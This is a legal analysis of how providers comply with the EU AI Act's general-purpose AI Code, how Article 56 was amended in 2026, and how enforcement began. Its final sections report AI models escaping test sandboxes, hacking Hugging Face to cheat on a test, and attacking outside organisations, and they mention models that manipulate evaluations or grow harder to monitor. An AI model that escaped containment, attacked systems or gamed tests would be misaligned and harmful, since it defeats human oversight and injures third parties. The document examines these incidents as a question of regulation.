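The guidelines do not bind providers, so Meta could decline to write a gap analysis and explain its compliance in another form. They restrict the Commission to some extent. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (C-189/02 P), a 2005 case about cartel fines, the Court of Justice held that an authority that publishes rules for its own conduct cannot depart from them in a particular case without good reason. A signatory could rely on that principle if the Commission ignored the Code and judged the signatory's conduct by another standard.

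The Commission also promised signatories that until August 2026 it would not fault them for failing to carry out every commitment immediately, and would treat them as acting in good faith. It made no such promise to providers outside the Code. In *EU Publishes Final Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the law firm William Fry suggested that this could become a two-tier system. The difference mattered less during that year because the Commission could not fine anybody. It may matter more if the Commission later examines what a provider outside the Code did between August 2025 and August 2026.

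A less visible advantage of signing is membership of the Signatory Taskforce, a group chaired by the AI Office and meant to make companies apply the Code consistently. Members can argue about what a vague measure requires before anyone accuses them of breaking it. Meta is not a member, but the taskforce's conclusions will probably influence how the Commission reads Meta's gap analysis.

### What "an approved code" means

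The Commission's 2025 guidelines treated an "approved" code as one assessed as adequate. The amending law of July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), removed approval by implementing act from Article 56(6) but left the word "approved" in Articles 53(4) and 55(2). On a literal reading, no provider can now adhere to an approved code, so OpenAI, like Meta, must demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance.

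In recital 41 of the amending law, the legislators explained that approving codes by implementing act was not strictly necessary, and that providers should be able to rely on codes "assessed as adequate". The recital cites Article 53(4) and Article 54(2) for this. The second reference is almost certainly a mistake for Article 55(2), since Article 54 concerns the representatives of providers from outside the EU, not codes.

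The Court held in *Nilsson* (C-162/97) in 1998 that a recital cannot change the meaning of a clear article. But Article 53(4) is not clear. It begins by letting providers rely on codes of practice, with no mention of approval, and the literal reading would make that permission useless.

The sentence containing "approved" does not work if read literally in any case. It applies to providers who do not adhere to an approved code "or" do not comply with a harmonised standard. Read that way, a company that fully followed a harmonised standard would still have to show alternative means of compliance because it had not also signed a code. The legislators obviously meant companies that do neither.

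So an approved code is best understood as one the Commission has assessed as adequate. The argument is a little weaker for the period before the amendment, when the Commission could have approved a code as a separate step. But the Commission would struggle to penalise a signatory for relying on the Commission's guidelines. Only the Court can settle the point, and it is unclear who would bring the case.

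### Whether the Code is a minimum for outsiders

Lawyers expected early on that the Code would become a standard for all providers. William Fry called it "something far closer to a baseline", and Perkins Coie's *Delayed EU Code of Practice Provides Compliance Framework for General-Purpose AI Models* suggested that it might become a de facto compliance standard.

Some later evidence for this comes from Mätzler, who infers from the AI Office's first information requests that the Office expects providers to have signed the Code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". Taken literally, that goes further than the Act, which requires non-signatories to comply with Articles 53 and 55, not with the Code's chapters. But this is one lawyer's paraphrase, and the AI Office may have chosen its words more carefully.

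The text of the Act suggests that the Code is not a strict minimum for providers outside it, because the legislators required equivalence elsewhere but not here. Articles 53(4) and 55(2) require only that a provider's alternative to the Code be "adequate", whereas Article 41 requires a provider that departs from common specifications to adopt an equivalent solution.

Even if the Code adds nothing to the Act, as the Commission maintains, a provider that does less than the Code requires doesn't necessarily breach the Act, because a measure can be enough to fulfil a duty without being the only way to fulfil it. A provider outside the Code that took three days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, instead of the Code's two, might still have done so "without undue delay", which is all that Article 55 requires.

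The Commission nevertheless has a strong reason not to accept much less from providers that have not signed than from signatories. If Meta could satisfy the Commission with clearly weaker safeguards, Google would have little reason to keep paying for stronger ones. Google could withdraw its signature at any time, or decline to sign an updated version of the Code, since the Commission will invite signatories to sign each one. The industry's minimum standard therefore depends on the weakest alternative the Commission accepts, at least for companies willing to face the extra scrutiny.

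### Trading one measure for another

A provider outside the Code may want to do less than the Code specifies on one point and more on another. Whether it may do so depends mainly on whether both measures serve the same duty.

Article 55 imposes four separate duties, so a provider cannot make up for failing one by excelling at another. For example, excellent cybersecurity would not excuse a provider that never evaluated its model. A provider also could not replace adversarial testing with another kind of evaluation, however thorough, because the article expressly requires adversarial testing.

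Providers have much more freedom in how they fulfil a duty. Suppose a company tests its model for ten business days instead of the 20 that the Code gives as an example, but uses three times as many testers and far more computing power. The Act sets no number of days, so the evaluation is probably adequate if the company can show that its testers found at least as much as a longer test would have. Similarly, the Code lets signatories replace a security measure with another that achieves the same purpose.

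Mitigation is harder. A company might release a model with weak safeguards against requests about biological weapons, and argue that it watches its users closely and bans those who misuse the model. That could work for a model available only through the company's own service, but not for one that people download, because the company can't see what they do with it.

A provider that replaces one safeguard with another must also show that the replacement works for each risk. Better protection against cyberattacks does not reduce the danger of harmful manipulation, and the duty to mitigate covers both. A company that gave the Commission a single overall score for its safeguards would hide how well they address each risk, which is what the Commission most needs to know.

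### Who has to prove what

How much a provider must prove depends on the route it has chosen:

| Route | What the provider must show | What the Commission must do to disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standard | That it follows the standard | Disprove compliance |
| The Code | That it carries out the commitments | Explain why this is not enough in the particular case |
| Alternative adequate means | What it does, and why that fulfils each duty | Explain what is missing or unconvincing |

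Articles 53(4) and 55(2) require a provider outside the Code to "demonstrate" its means of compliance. A company with excellent safeguards that refused to describe them would arguably break the Act for that reason alone. Signatories must also produce evidence, but the Commission has already accepted their method. The difference is mostly the extra effort a provider outside the Code needs to convince the Commission that its own method is adequate.

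If the Commission wants to impose a fine, the burden shifts to it to prove an infringement. In *Hüls* (C-199/92 P, 1999), the Court applied the presumption of innocence to fines under competition law, and it would very probably do the same here. If a gap analysis left the Commission with doubts about Meta's compliance, it would have to use its powers to obtain documents or test the model, and then show which duty Meta had failed to carry out, before it could fine the company.

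A company that explains itself badly but does nothing obviously wrong puts the Commission in a fairly awkward position. The Commission can keep asking questions, which takes up both sides' time, or do the technical work of finding out whether the company's safeguards are good enough.

### A provider without outside evaluators

A hypothetical company that has not signed the Code is about to release a model with systemic risk. The model is considerably more capable than the company's last one. The company's staff have tested it for 40 business days and think the risks are acceptable. No outsider has tested it, and the company never looked for one to do so.

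A gap analysis would show that the company does not meet the conditions for either of the Code's two exceptions, so it cannot argue that a signatory in its place could have done the same.

A provider outside the Code that defends its own internal evaluation would have to begin with the law. Article 55 does not specify who must conduct evaluations, and recital 114 accepts internal testing as an alternative to external testing. This is a good argument, so the Commission probably cannot reject the evaluation solely because the provider's own employees carried it out.

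The Commission's best reply is that evaluations must reflect the state of the art, and that leading developers already use outside evaluators before release. The company could answer that Article 55 applies this standard to "protocols and tools", which describe how a test works, not who runs it. The wording favors the company. But the company would still have to show that its results are reliable, which is harder without outside evaluators because its own staff may have shares in the company or managers who want an early release.

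So it would need evidence that it has replaced what outside evaluators contribute:

| What outsiders contribute | What the company could show instead |
|---|---|
| Independence from those who want to release the model | Testers who report directly to the board, whose pay does not depend on the release, and who have delayed one before |
| Specialist knowledge, such as expertise in dangerous pathogens | Employees with comparable qualifications, and a record of what they tested |
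| A fresh approach that may reveal what the developers missed | Two internal teams that designed their tests separately, with both sets of results |
| A judgement that the company cannot quietly discard | All test records sent to the AI Office before release, including unfavourable ones |

The company could borrow from the Code to set this up. Signatories must assign responsibility for risk assurance, meaning checks on whether the company's risk management works, separately from responsibility for the risks themselves. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses that commitment and includes a checklist for carrying it out. It takes into account proportionality and the principle that a rule should achieve its purpose. A dispute over a provider outside the Code would involve the same two principles. The company could invoke proportionality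 if outside testing were very expensive for it, and the Commission could point to the purpose of evaluation if the internal testers had never found anything that delayed a release.

Cost would be a poor argument for a company the size of Meta. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that in September 2026 Meta joined Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI in a White House pact that focuses on independent audits and internal controls. Having accepted outside auditors under that pact, Meta could hardly tell the Commission that it cannot let outsiders see its work. The pact does not necessarily commit Meta to outside tests of its models, though, because an audit may only examine a company's procedures.

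Testing a model after release does not replace testing it before, though a developer that releases its models for download might argue that it needs no outside evaluators because any researcher can test the model afterwards. That access is a real advantage for research, but if an outsider discovers in the second week that the model can help someone make a biological weapon, the developer can't recall the copies people have already downloaded.

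If the company could support every row of the table, it would probably have an adequate alternative, even though it does less than the Code on a measure many people consider one of the Code's most important. Evidence of the 40 days of testing alone would probably not be enough. If the company could support more than that but not every row, the AI Office would probably want to test the model itself, and a good result would largely supply the outside check that the company had left out.

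## November 2025 to July 2026: the amendment of Article 56 and whether the power survives

The Commission proposed the AI omnibus, the law that amended Article 56, on 19 November 2025. Its main purpose was to delay the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. In two smaller changes, the Commission asked the European Parliament and Council to remove its own power to approve codes of practice by implementing act, both for general-purpose AI models under Article 56(6) and for AI-generated content under Article 50(7).

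The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment. It described the amendments as technical and saw no policy options that it could meaningfully compare. That is fair for signatories, who lost nothing they had been using because the Commission had never approved the Code. The change mattered more to companies outside the Code. On one reading of "general validity", approval would have made the Code binding even on companies that had refused to sign it, such as Meta, and the amendment removed that risk.

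The Commission's proposal contained a drafting mistake. It replaced only the first subparagraph of Article 56(6), but the approval power was in the second, so read literally, the proposal left the power in place. The Commission's explanatory notes made clear that it meant to remove the power, and by February 2026 the Council's draft replaced the whole paragraph. The Commission's replacement text never changed and became the new Article 56(6).

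### France's objection

In February 2026, the Council presidency asked the member states for written comments on its second compromise text. The Council of the European Union's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) contains the 21 replies. France entered a "strong reservation" on both changes and asked the Council to delete the amendment to Article 56(6). It argued that consulting the AI Board does not give governments the same legal certainty or oversight as a committee vote, and called implementing acts "the only mechanism that guarantees Member States' effective control". No other government commented on the text of Article 56(6) in that round.

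France wanted governments to have a vote on codes, whatever the codes required, but it was not asking for stricter rules. In the same document, it proposed raising the compute threshold for systemic risk from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations, which would have freed many models from the presumption that they pose such a risk.

France somewhat overstated the importance of that vote. Governments would have voted only if the Commission had asked for approval, and in August 2025 the Commission found the Code adequate without asking. But France did not mention that the amendment also reduced governments' role in assessing codes. Under the 2024 text, the Board assessed a code jointly with the AI Office, and now it only gives an opinion.

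Estonia had the opposite concern about the parallel text on AI-generated content, where the Council's draft had the Commission and the Board assess codes together. It objected to naming the Board separately because it mistakenly considered the Board, which represents the member states, part of the Commission's structure. Under the final law, the Commission assesses both kinds of code and must consult the Board.

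The European Parliament (2026) adopted its position on 16 June, and the Council accepted it on 29 June. Both signed the regulation on 8 July, and it entered into force on 27 July.

### The old and new Article 56(6)

| | 2024 text | Text since 27 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who monitors whether a code achieves its objectives | AI Office and Board | Commission and Board |
| Who assesses whether a code covers Articles 53 and 55 | AI Office and Board | Commission, "taking utmost account" of the Board's opinion |
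| Who publishes the assessment | AI Office and Board | Commission |
| Approval with general validity | Commission may approve a code by implementing act, after a committee vote | Removed |

Replacing "AI Office" with "Commission" has no legal effect, because the Act treats the two as the same, but changing the Board's role does. The Act does not define "utmost account", but EU telecoms law also uses the phrase. In *Koninklijke KPN* (C-28/15), a 2016 case about what telephone companies may charge each other, national regulators had to take utmost account of a Commission recommendation. The Court of Justice held that a regulator should normally follow the recommendation but may depart from it if it gives reasons. If the Court applied the same approach here, the Commission could go against the Board's advice and find a code inadequate, but it would have to explain why.

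This also removes a gap in the 2024 text, which did not cover disagreement between the AI Office and the Board. The same body now assesses a code and may decide to write common rules, so paragraph 9 works better than before.

The amending regulation makes only one change to Article 56, replacing paragraph 6, and leaves paragraph 9 unchanged. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up version of the Act, shows no additions or deletions in paragraph 9. That paragraph still contains the dates of 2 May and 2 August 2025, although both had passed before the Commission proposed the omnibus.

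### Why the legislators removed approval

The legislators gave their reasons in recital 41, which is on EUR-Lex, the EU's online database of law. To make the Act easier to implement, they wrote, the Commission should set uniform conditions only where this is "strictly necessary". Because codes of practice have limited legal effect and do not grant a presumption of conformity, they concluded that the Commission does not need an implementing act to approve them.

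The Commission's proposal had contained only the general aim. Negotiators added the argument about limited legal effect and the assurance that providers can rely on a code assessed as adequate. On the same grounds, the legislators replaced a third implementing power, over a template for monitoring high-risk systems after sale, with a duty to publish guidance.

The argument would not have worked for the Spanish draft of November 2023. Under that draft, approval carried a presumption of conformity, so governments had good reason to want a vote. After negotiators dropped the presumption, approval had much less effect.

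The argument is weaker when applied to general validity. The Code had limited legal effect partly because the Commission had not approved it, so that limited effect is a poor reason to remove the power that might have extended the Code to every provider. Someone who wanted the Code to bind Meta could accept recital 41's account of the Code's present status and still want to keep that power.

Recital 41 also wrongly describes the amendment as removing the Commission's implementing powers from Article 50(7). The new Article 50(7) still lets the Commission adopt common rules by implementing act. The legislators must have meant only the power to approve codes.

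### Article 50(7) and the code on AI-generated content

Article 50 contains two duties that a code can help with. Paragraph 2 requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output so that software can detect it as artificial. Paragraph 4 requires deployers (those who use such systems professionally) to disclose deepfakes and certain AI-generated texts on matters of public interest. Both duties have exceptions, such as the one for text that a person has reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility.

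The Commission had proposed that it "may" assess a code on these duties, and only against paragraph 2. In the final text it "shall" assess the code, against both paragraphs. The resulting power is similar to the one in Article 56, with some differences that bear on how to read the older provision:

| | Code for general-purpose AI models, Article 56 | Code on AI-generated content, Article 50(7) |
|---|---|---|
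| Test | Whether the code covers the obligations | Whether following the code is adequate to ensure compliance |
| Common rules if nobody finishes a code | Yes | No provision |
| Common rules if the Commission finds a code inadequate | Yes | Yes |
| Date attached to the power | 2 August 2025 | None |
| Member-state vote on common rules | Examination procedure | Examination procedure |

The test in Article 50(7) is worded more strictly than the one in Article 56(6). A code might touch on every duty and still leave a company that follows it short of compliance. The difference is small if "covers" in Article 56(6) is read substantively, which makes the most sense, but a provider defending a weak code would point it out.

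The Commission found the code on AI-generated content adequate on 8 July 2026, the day Parliament and the Council signed the omnibus. It calls the code an adequate voluntary tool for both providers and deployers. The new Article 50(7) did not yet apply, so the Commission could still have approved the code by implementing act under the old version. It issued an opinion instead, as it had for the Code in 2025, so it never used its approval power for either code.

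The finding came less than a month before the duties in Article 50 began to apply on 2 August 2026. If the Commission later concludes that the code is no longer adequate, it can propose common rules under Article 50(7) at any time.

### Three readings of Article 56(9)

For general-purpose AI models, the date is a problem. Article 56(9) begins "If, by 2 August 2025, a code of practice cannot be finalised". It then adds an alternative, "or if the AI Office deems it is not adequate" after its assessment under paragraph 6. The drafters finished the Code before that date, and the Commission found it adequate with a day to spare. There are three main ways to understand what happened to the power:

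- **It has lapsed.** The date applies to both conditions. Neither was met by 2 August 2025, so the Commission can no longer impose common rules under this provision.
- **It can revive.** The date applies only to an unfinished code. If the Commission reassesses the Code and finds it inadequate, it can impose common rules.
- **It applies only to a revised code.** The favourable finding settled the matter for the 2025 text, but a new version needs a new assessment, and the Commission can impose common rules if that version is inadequate.

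The choice between them would matter a great deal in practice:

| Could the Commission impose common rules if... | Lapsed | Can revive | Revised code only |
|---|---|---|---|
| it finds in 2027 that the 2025 Code no longer covers a duty? | No | Yes | No |
| it finds a revised code inadequate? | No | Yes | Yes |
| the drafters fail to finish a revision? | No | Only if it also finds the 2025 Code inadequate | No |

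The Commission has not adopted common rules, so the EU courts have had none to review. Its 2025 opinion left open the possibility of reassessing the Code, but that does not establish that the Commission could then adopt common rules.

### What the date applies to

The English wording favours the view that the power can revive. The legislators put the date inside the first condition and began the second with its own "if". Someone who says "If, by Friday, the plumber hasn't come, or if the repair is no good, call me" presumably still wants a call when the repair fails on Sunday. The legislators could have made the date clearly apply to both conditions by writing a single "if", followed by the date and the two alternatives.

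The Act is equally authentic in all 24 official EU languages, and the Court held in *CILFIT* (283/81) in 1982 that interpreting EU law requires comparing the language versions. An argument from one repeated English word therefore could not settle the case on its own.

A stronger argument is that, if the date applied to both conditions, the power would have depended on how quickly the Commission assessed the Code. The assessment took about three weeks in 2025. If it had taken four, as it did for the code on AI-generated content, it would have ended around 7 August, and the Commission would have lost the power to impose common rules however bad the Code was. The drafters could also have removed the power by delivering the text on 1 August. It is hard to believe that the legislators intended either result.

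The Court tries to avoid results like that. In *Saarland* (187/87), a 1988 case about a French nuclear power station near the German border, it held that when a provision has several possible interpretations and only one keeps it effective, that interpretation should prevail. The Commission's power to respond to an inadequate code would have little effect if it ended before anyone had used a code.

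A provider would answer that the paragraph is about the launch of the system. Its first sentence requires codes to be ready by 2 May 2025, and the Commission's fallback was meant for the day the duties began. On this reading, the fallback was no longer needed once the duties applied and an adequate code existed. The provider could add that the Commission has only the powers the legislators gave it, and that companies should be able to tell from the text when those powers end.

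This argument is reasonable, but it explains the date better for an unfinished code than for an inadequate one. A cut-off is needed to settle when an unfinished code has failed, since drafters can always ask for another month, but the Commission's finding is enough to establish that an inadequate code has failed.

The date also does not limit when the Commission may act. If the drafters had failed to finish a code by 2 August 2025, the paragraph would not have set a deadline for the Commission to adopt common rules. So even the provider's reading doesn't give companies a date after which they could be sure the Commission would not impose such rules, unless a code passed its assessment in time.

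### Recital 117

Recital 117 of the AI Act best supports the view that the power has lapsed. It describes the same fallback but uses only one "if", and links both an unfinished and an inadequate code to the time when the Act becomes applicable. The natural reading is that the Commission could impose common rules only if it had found the code inadequate by then.

There are three reasons not to give the recital much weight:

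- If the repeated "if" makes Article 56(9) clear, the recital cannot add a deadline to the second condition.
- The recital is imprecise about the date. The duties on model providers began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the general date of application of the Act was 2 August 2026. A reader could take the recital to mean either. Both dates have passed, so this does not save the power, but it suggests that the recital's authors were summarising the article and not setting a second deadline.
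- The same sentence describes approval with general validity, which no longer exists. The omnibus changed the article and left the recital as it was, so that part of the recital is out of date.

If the Court thought the article was ambiguous, however, it would look first to recital 117, and a provider's lawyers would cite that recital prominently. The recital is the main reason to doubt that the power survives.

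### The duty to keep monitoring

Article 56(6) requires the Commission to monitor regularly whether codes achieve their objectives. The legislators repeated that duty in 2026, almost a year after the date in paragraph 9. If the power has lapsed, the Commission must still monitor the Code but can't replace it with common rules if it fails.

That would be odd, though not absurd, because a finding of inadequacy would still stop signatories from relying on the Code. So the duty to monitor supports the view that the power can revive, but doesn't prove it.

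Under the new wording, the Commission "shall assess" whether codes cover the obligations and "shall regularly monitor" whether they achieve their objectives. Because "regularly" applies only to monitoring, an opponent could argue that the Commission assesses each text once and then only monitors it. The opponent could add that paragraph 9 depends on the assessment, which the 2025 Code has already passed.

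A code can stop covering the duty to evaluate models without any change to its text, which is a problem for this argument. By 2028, for example, researchers may have found that models routinely recognise and manipulate the tests that were standard in 2025, and that a better method exists. If the Code's fixed provisions prevented its use, the Code would no longer cover the duty, and an assessment from 2025 would not help to establish that. The legislators would have had to say explicitly that the Commission may assess the Code only once, and they did not.

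### Whether a revised code is a new start

Limiting the power to revised codes has some appeal as a compromise, because it gives signatories certainty about the text they signed while letting the Commission respond to a later one. The wording allows this limit, since paragraph 9 refers to "a code of practice" and other paragraphs refer to codes in the plural. A revised code would also need its own assessment, because providers can rely only on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate.

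But Article 56(8) describes the "review and adaptation" of codes, which sounds like changing an existing code rather than creating a new one. If a revised version is still the same code, then allowing common rules after a second assessment means accepting that the power can revive.

This compromise would also give providers that liked the 2025 Code an incentive to prevent any revision from being finished, because that would protect them from common rules. If they succeeded, they would regain the veto that the fallback was meant to deny them, and the 2025 text would become permanent.

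If the Commission found a revised code inadequate while the 2025 Code was still adequate, the wording of paragraph 9 seems to let it impose common rules, but it would have trouble explaining why they were needed, because signatories could keep following the 2025 Code. The Commission would probably have to show that both versions were inadequate, which is another reason to doubt that the power depends on a revision.

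### What the 2026 amendment suggests

Both sides can draw an argument from Article 50(7). A provider would argue that the legislators set no date for the power in that article, so the date in Article 56(9) must mean something. The contrast predates the omnibus, since the 2024 version of Article 50(7) also let the Commission adopt common rules without a deadline.

The date still has a meaning if it applies only to an unfinished code. Article 50(7) does not cover a code that is never finished, so it needs no date. The two provisions use similar wording for an inadequate code. The contrast between them is therefore weak support for the view that the power has lapsed.

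Article 50(7) can also support the opposite view. The Commission now assesses both codes by the same procedure. If the power in Article 56(9) has lapsed, an unfavourable assessment could lead to common rules on labelling deepfakes but not on testing whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon. Legislators can make that choice, but recital 41 appears to contain no argument for it.

The aim of the omnibus also suggests, though not very strongly, that the power survives. The legislators wanted to remove implementing powers that were not strictly necessary, and reasoned that a code with limited legal effect does not need one. But common rules bind every provider, and the Commission could not adopt them by issuing an opinion. Uniform conditions are also easiest to justify as necessary when a code has failed. So keeping Article 56(9) is consistent with recital 41.

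Little more can be inferred from the fact that the legislators left paragraph 9 alone. If they had thought the power was dead, a simplification law would have been a good place to delete it. But they also left the requirement to have codes ready by 2 May 2025, which no longer has any effect. They may not have thought about paragraph 9 at all. France, for example, complained that governments were losing their vote on codes and did not mention that they would still have one on common rules.

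### How safely the Commission could use the power

The view that the power can revive is the most convincing of the three. It fits the structure of the sentence, avoids the strange result that a slow assessment would have ended the power, and lets the Commission act on what it learns from monitoring. Recital 117 is a serious obstacle to this view, and a court could reasonably give it more weight. The Commission would probably win, but the risk of losing is too large to ignore.

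A provider challenging common rules would very likely raise this point before disputing their content, because the whole measure would fall if the Commission had no power to act. Under Article 278 TFEU, an action for annulment does not suspend the measure, so providers would have to follow the rules during the case unless the court ordered otherwise. But officials might spend a year or more writing the rules and getting them through the committee, and then have them annulled because of a date.

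The Commission could reduce the risk by waiting for a revised code. If it found the revised code inadequate and explained why the 2025 text had also stopped covering the obligations, it would meet the conditions both for reviving the power and for applying it to a revised code. Only a court that thought the power had lapsed entirely would then rule against the Commission. Waiting would delay any common rules, and this approach works only if the drafters produce a revision.

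If a court held that the power had lapsed, the Commission could still adopt common specifications under Article 41. It would first have to ask the European standards bodies for a harmonised standard and show that they had refused, missed the deadline or delivered an unsatisfactory one. Otherwise, the Commission would have to ask Parliament and the Council to amend Article 56(9), which they could do by deleting "by 2 August 2025".

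## August to December 2026: enforcement begins

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to act against individual providers, whether or not it can still impose common rules on the whole industry. It can do so without finding the Code inadequate and without a committee vote. National authorities began enforcing other parts of the Act on the same day, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026), but they have no authority over general-purpose AI models.

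### What the Commission can do to a provider

The powers are in four articles of the Act, which 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, lists together. The table adds the main conditions that the Act attaches to each:

| Article | What the Commission may do | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | The request must state its legal basis and purpose and set a deadline |
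| 92 | Evaluate a model, with access to the source code if needed | The AI Office must consult the AI Board; either the information it has is insufficient, or it is investigating a systemic risk |
| 93 | Request that a provider comply with Articles 53 and 54, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | The request must be necessary and appropriate; for reducing a risk, an evaluation must first have raised a serious and substantiated concern |
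| 101 | Impose a fine | The infringement must be intentional or negligent, and the provider may first respond to preliminary findings |

The Commission would normally ask for information first, evaluate the model if the answers are not good enough, and then request changes. Although Article 93 describes these as requests, the Commission can fine a provider that ignores them.

Article 93 lets the Commission tell a provider to comply with Article 53, and with Article 54 on representatives in the EU, but it oddly does not mention Article 55, which contains the extra duties for systemic risk. If a provider neglects those duties, the Commission can get better safeguards only by fining it, or by evaluating the model and finding a serious concern. The article allows a recall without such an evaluation or finding, but a court would probably expect an evaluation before such a drastic step, because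 EU measures must be proportionate.

A provider can also offer its own measures to reduce a systemic risk, and Article 93 lets the Commission make them binding and close the matter. For example, a company could promise to have outsiders check the isolation of its test environments every three months. Neither the Act nor the Code specifies such checks, but if the Commission accepted the promise by formal decision, it would bind that company, though not its competitors.

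The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It is therefore €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million, and €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. The Commission can also fine a company for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) notes that refusing an information request is enough by itself for a fine.

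Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. This later deadline matters little for frontier models, because companies replace their best models within months, but it matters more for old downloadable models that people still use. Updates are harder to classify because the Commission counts a model's life from its main training run. A provider could argue that a 2026 update built on an old run is still the old model and has the extra year.

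### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, described them in an interview published two days later in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. She did not name the companies but confirmed that they included some developers of the "most advanced" models. Other providers received no safety questions because the Commission had been in close contact with them for months.

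The safety questions covered four subjects:

- how companies protect their models and physical infrastructure, so that neither people nor an AI can steal a model;
- how much access they give outside evaluators;
- what they do with safety recommendations from outside the company;
- how they monitor the use of a model after release.

The AI Office also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. Virkkunen said the office had contacted developers that had not published the summary of their training content or had not answered earlier informal questions. Radiocor's *AI*, an Italian news agency report of 1 September, instead says that about 30 companies were answering questions on safety, transparency and copyright. The two accounts are consistent if most companies received only the basic questions. Mätzler supports this reading, writing that providers of models with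 systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55.

Mätzler's firm, Prighter, sells representation services to providers, including acting as the EU representative that many foreign companies must appoint. The firm has therefore dealt with the AI Office for its clients, but it also gains if providers think compliance is difficult. His account of the dates and subjects is probably reliable, but his view of what the AI Office expects deserves more caution.

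The question about outside evaluators is the most interesting of the four because Article 55 does not mention them. It suggests that the AI Office considers outside access relevant to whether a company evaluates its models properly. The Office has not said that a company without outside evaluators breaks the law, and an information request would be the wrong place to say so.

According to Mätzler, the AI Office titled each letter "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company may decline to answer a simple request but not one the Commission makes by formal decision. Euractiv describes a similar sequence under the AI Act, in which the Commission sends a second request if a company does not answer the first, and can fine the company if it ignores both. Article 91 itself does not distinguish between the two kinds of request and obliges providers to supply whatever the Commission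 requests.

### Who received them

In October, Virkkunen told the German news agency dpa that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic and had also sent binding requests to several Chinese companies, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). The Chinese companies remain unnamed. No Chinese developer has signed the Code, so the requests show that the AI Office does not supervise only signatories.

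The date of the first requests to OpenAI and Anthropic is less clear. Inside IT links them to the 30 or more requests that the Commission had already confirmed, which would date them to August. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that Bloomberg dates the requests about the summer's incidents to October. The companies may well have received general questions in August and questions about the incidents later, but no public source confirms this.

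### The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, including its flagship Sol, had escaped from a secure test environment. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the models reached the internet by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in another company's software. They then broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to cheat on the test they were taking. Soon afterwards, Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

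These were the best-known of many cases. The Loss of Control Observatory, a project of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, counted more than 300 incidents of AI "out of control" in July and 1,600 over the year so far, according to Radiocor. It is hard to tell from the count how serious the typical incident was.

The AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information after it judged the documents they had volunteered to be insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a blog post summarising a Euronews article. By late November the Commission had asked further questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, a publication of the Future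 of Life Institute. It also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could begin in December or January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was "currently assessing the replies received". As of 6 December, the Commission had not announced an investigation or a fine.

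### Whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing

The incidents may fall outside the Act. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raised this doubt in October, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute the Act's reach. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market. Both companies were testing when their models escaped, so they can argue that this exclusion applies.

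The Commission can reasonably answer that Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may come from the *development* of a model, as well as from its release and use. If everything before release were exempt, the word "development" would have almost no effect. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, which fits this reading.

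The two provisions can be read so that each has some effect. A model that never leaves the laboratory would stay outside the Act, but a company that places a model on the market would have to show that it had dealt with the risks of developing that model. On that reading, much depends on which models escaped and when OpenAI released them. If Sol was already on sale in the EU when it attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI could not easily claim that the test came before release. A research prototype that OpenAI never sold would be a much harder case for the Commission.

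Article 2(8) also contains an exception for testing in real-world conditions, which seems to be about tests that a developer deliberately runs in the real world. A model that attacks a real company has reached the real world, but it would be a stretch to apply the exception to the incidents, because the developers had meant to keep their models isolated.

The timing would be a problem even if the Act applied. The companies' duties under Article 55 already applied in July 2026, but Article 101 did not apply until 2 August. In *Dansk Rørindustri*, the Court of Justice held that the ban on retroactive penalties applies to competition fines, and a provider would rely on the same principle here. OpenAI and Anthropic are also signatories, and the Commission had promised to treat signatories as acting in good faith during that first year.

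The Commission would therefore have a stronger case if it relied on what the companies did after 2 August. If a company still had not revised its risk assessment in October, for instance, its failure would have continued into the period when the Commission could impose fines. The Commission has asked the companies how they have changed their practices since the incidents, and their answers would help it build such a case.

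### The AI Office's capacity

In late July 2026, days before the powers took effect, the AI Office unit responsible for evaluating frontier models had 36 staff, according to Stan's article. The office as a whole is larger because it also needs lawyers and policy staff for its other work. Mätzler notes that the office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

Thirty-six people could probably investigate two companies thoroughly, but supervising every provider of frontier models would be harder. The experts who wrote the Code assumed that about 5 to 15 providers would follow the safety and security chapter, which would leave between two and seven people for each provider. They would have to read every model report, follow up on incidents, examine the alternatives that providers outside the Code propose, and test some models themselves. A provider may also release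 several models a year.

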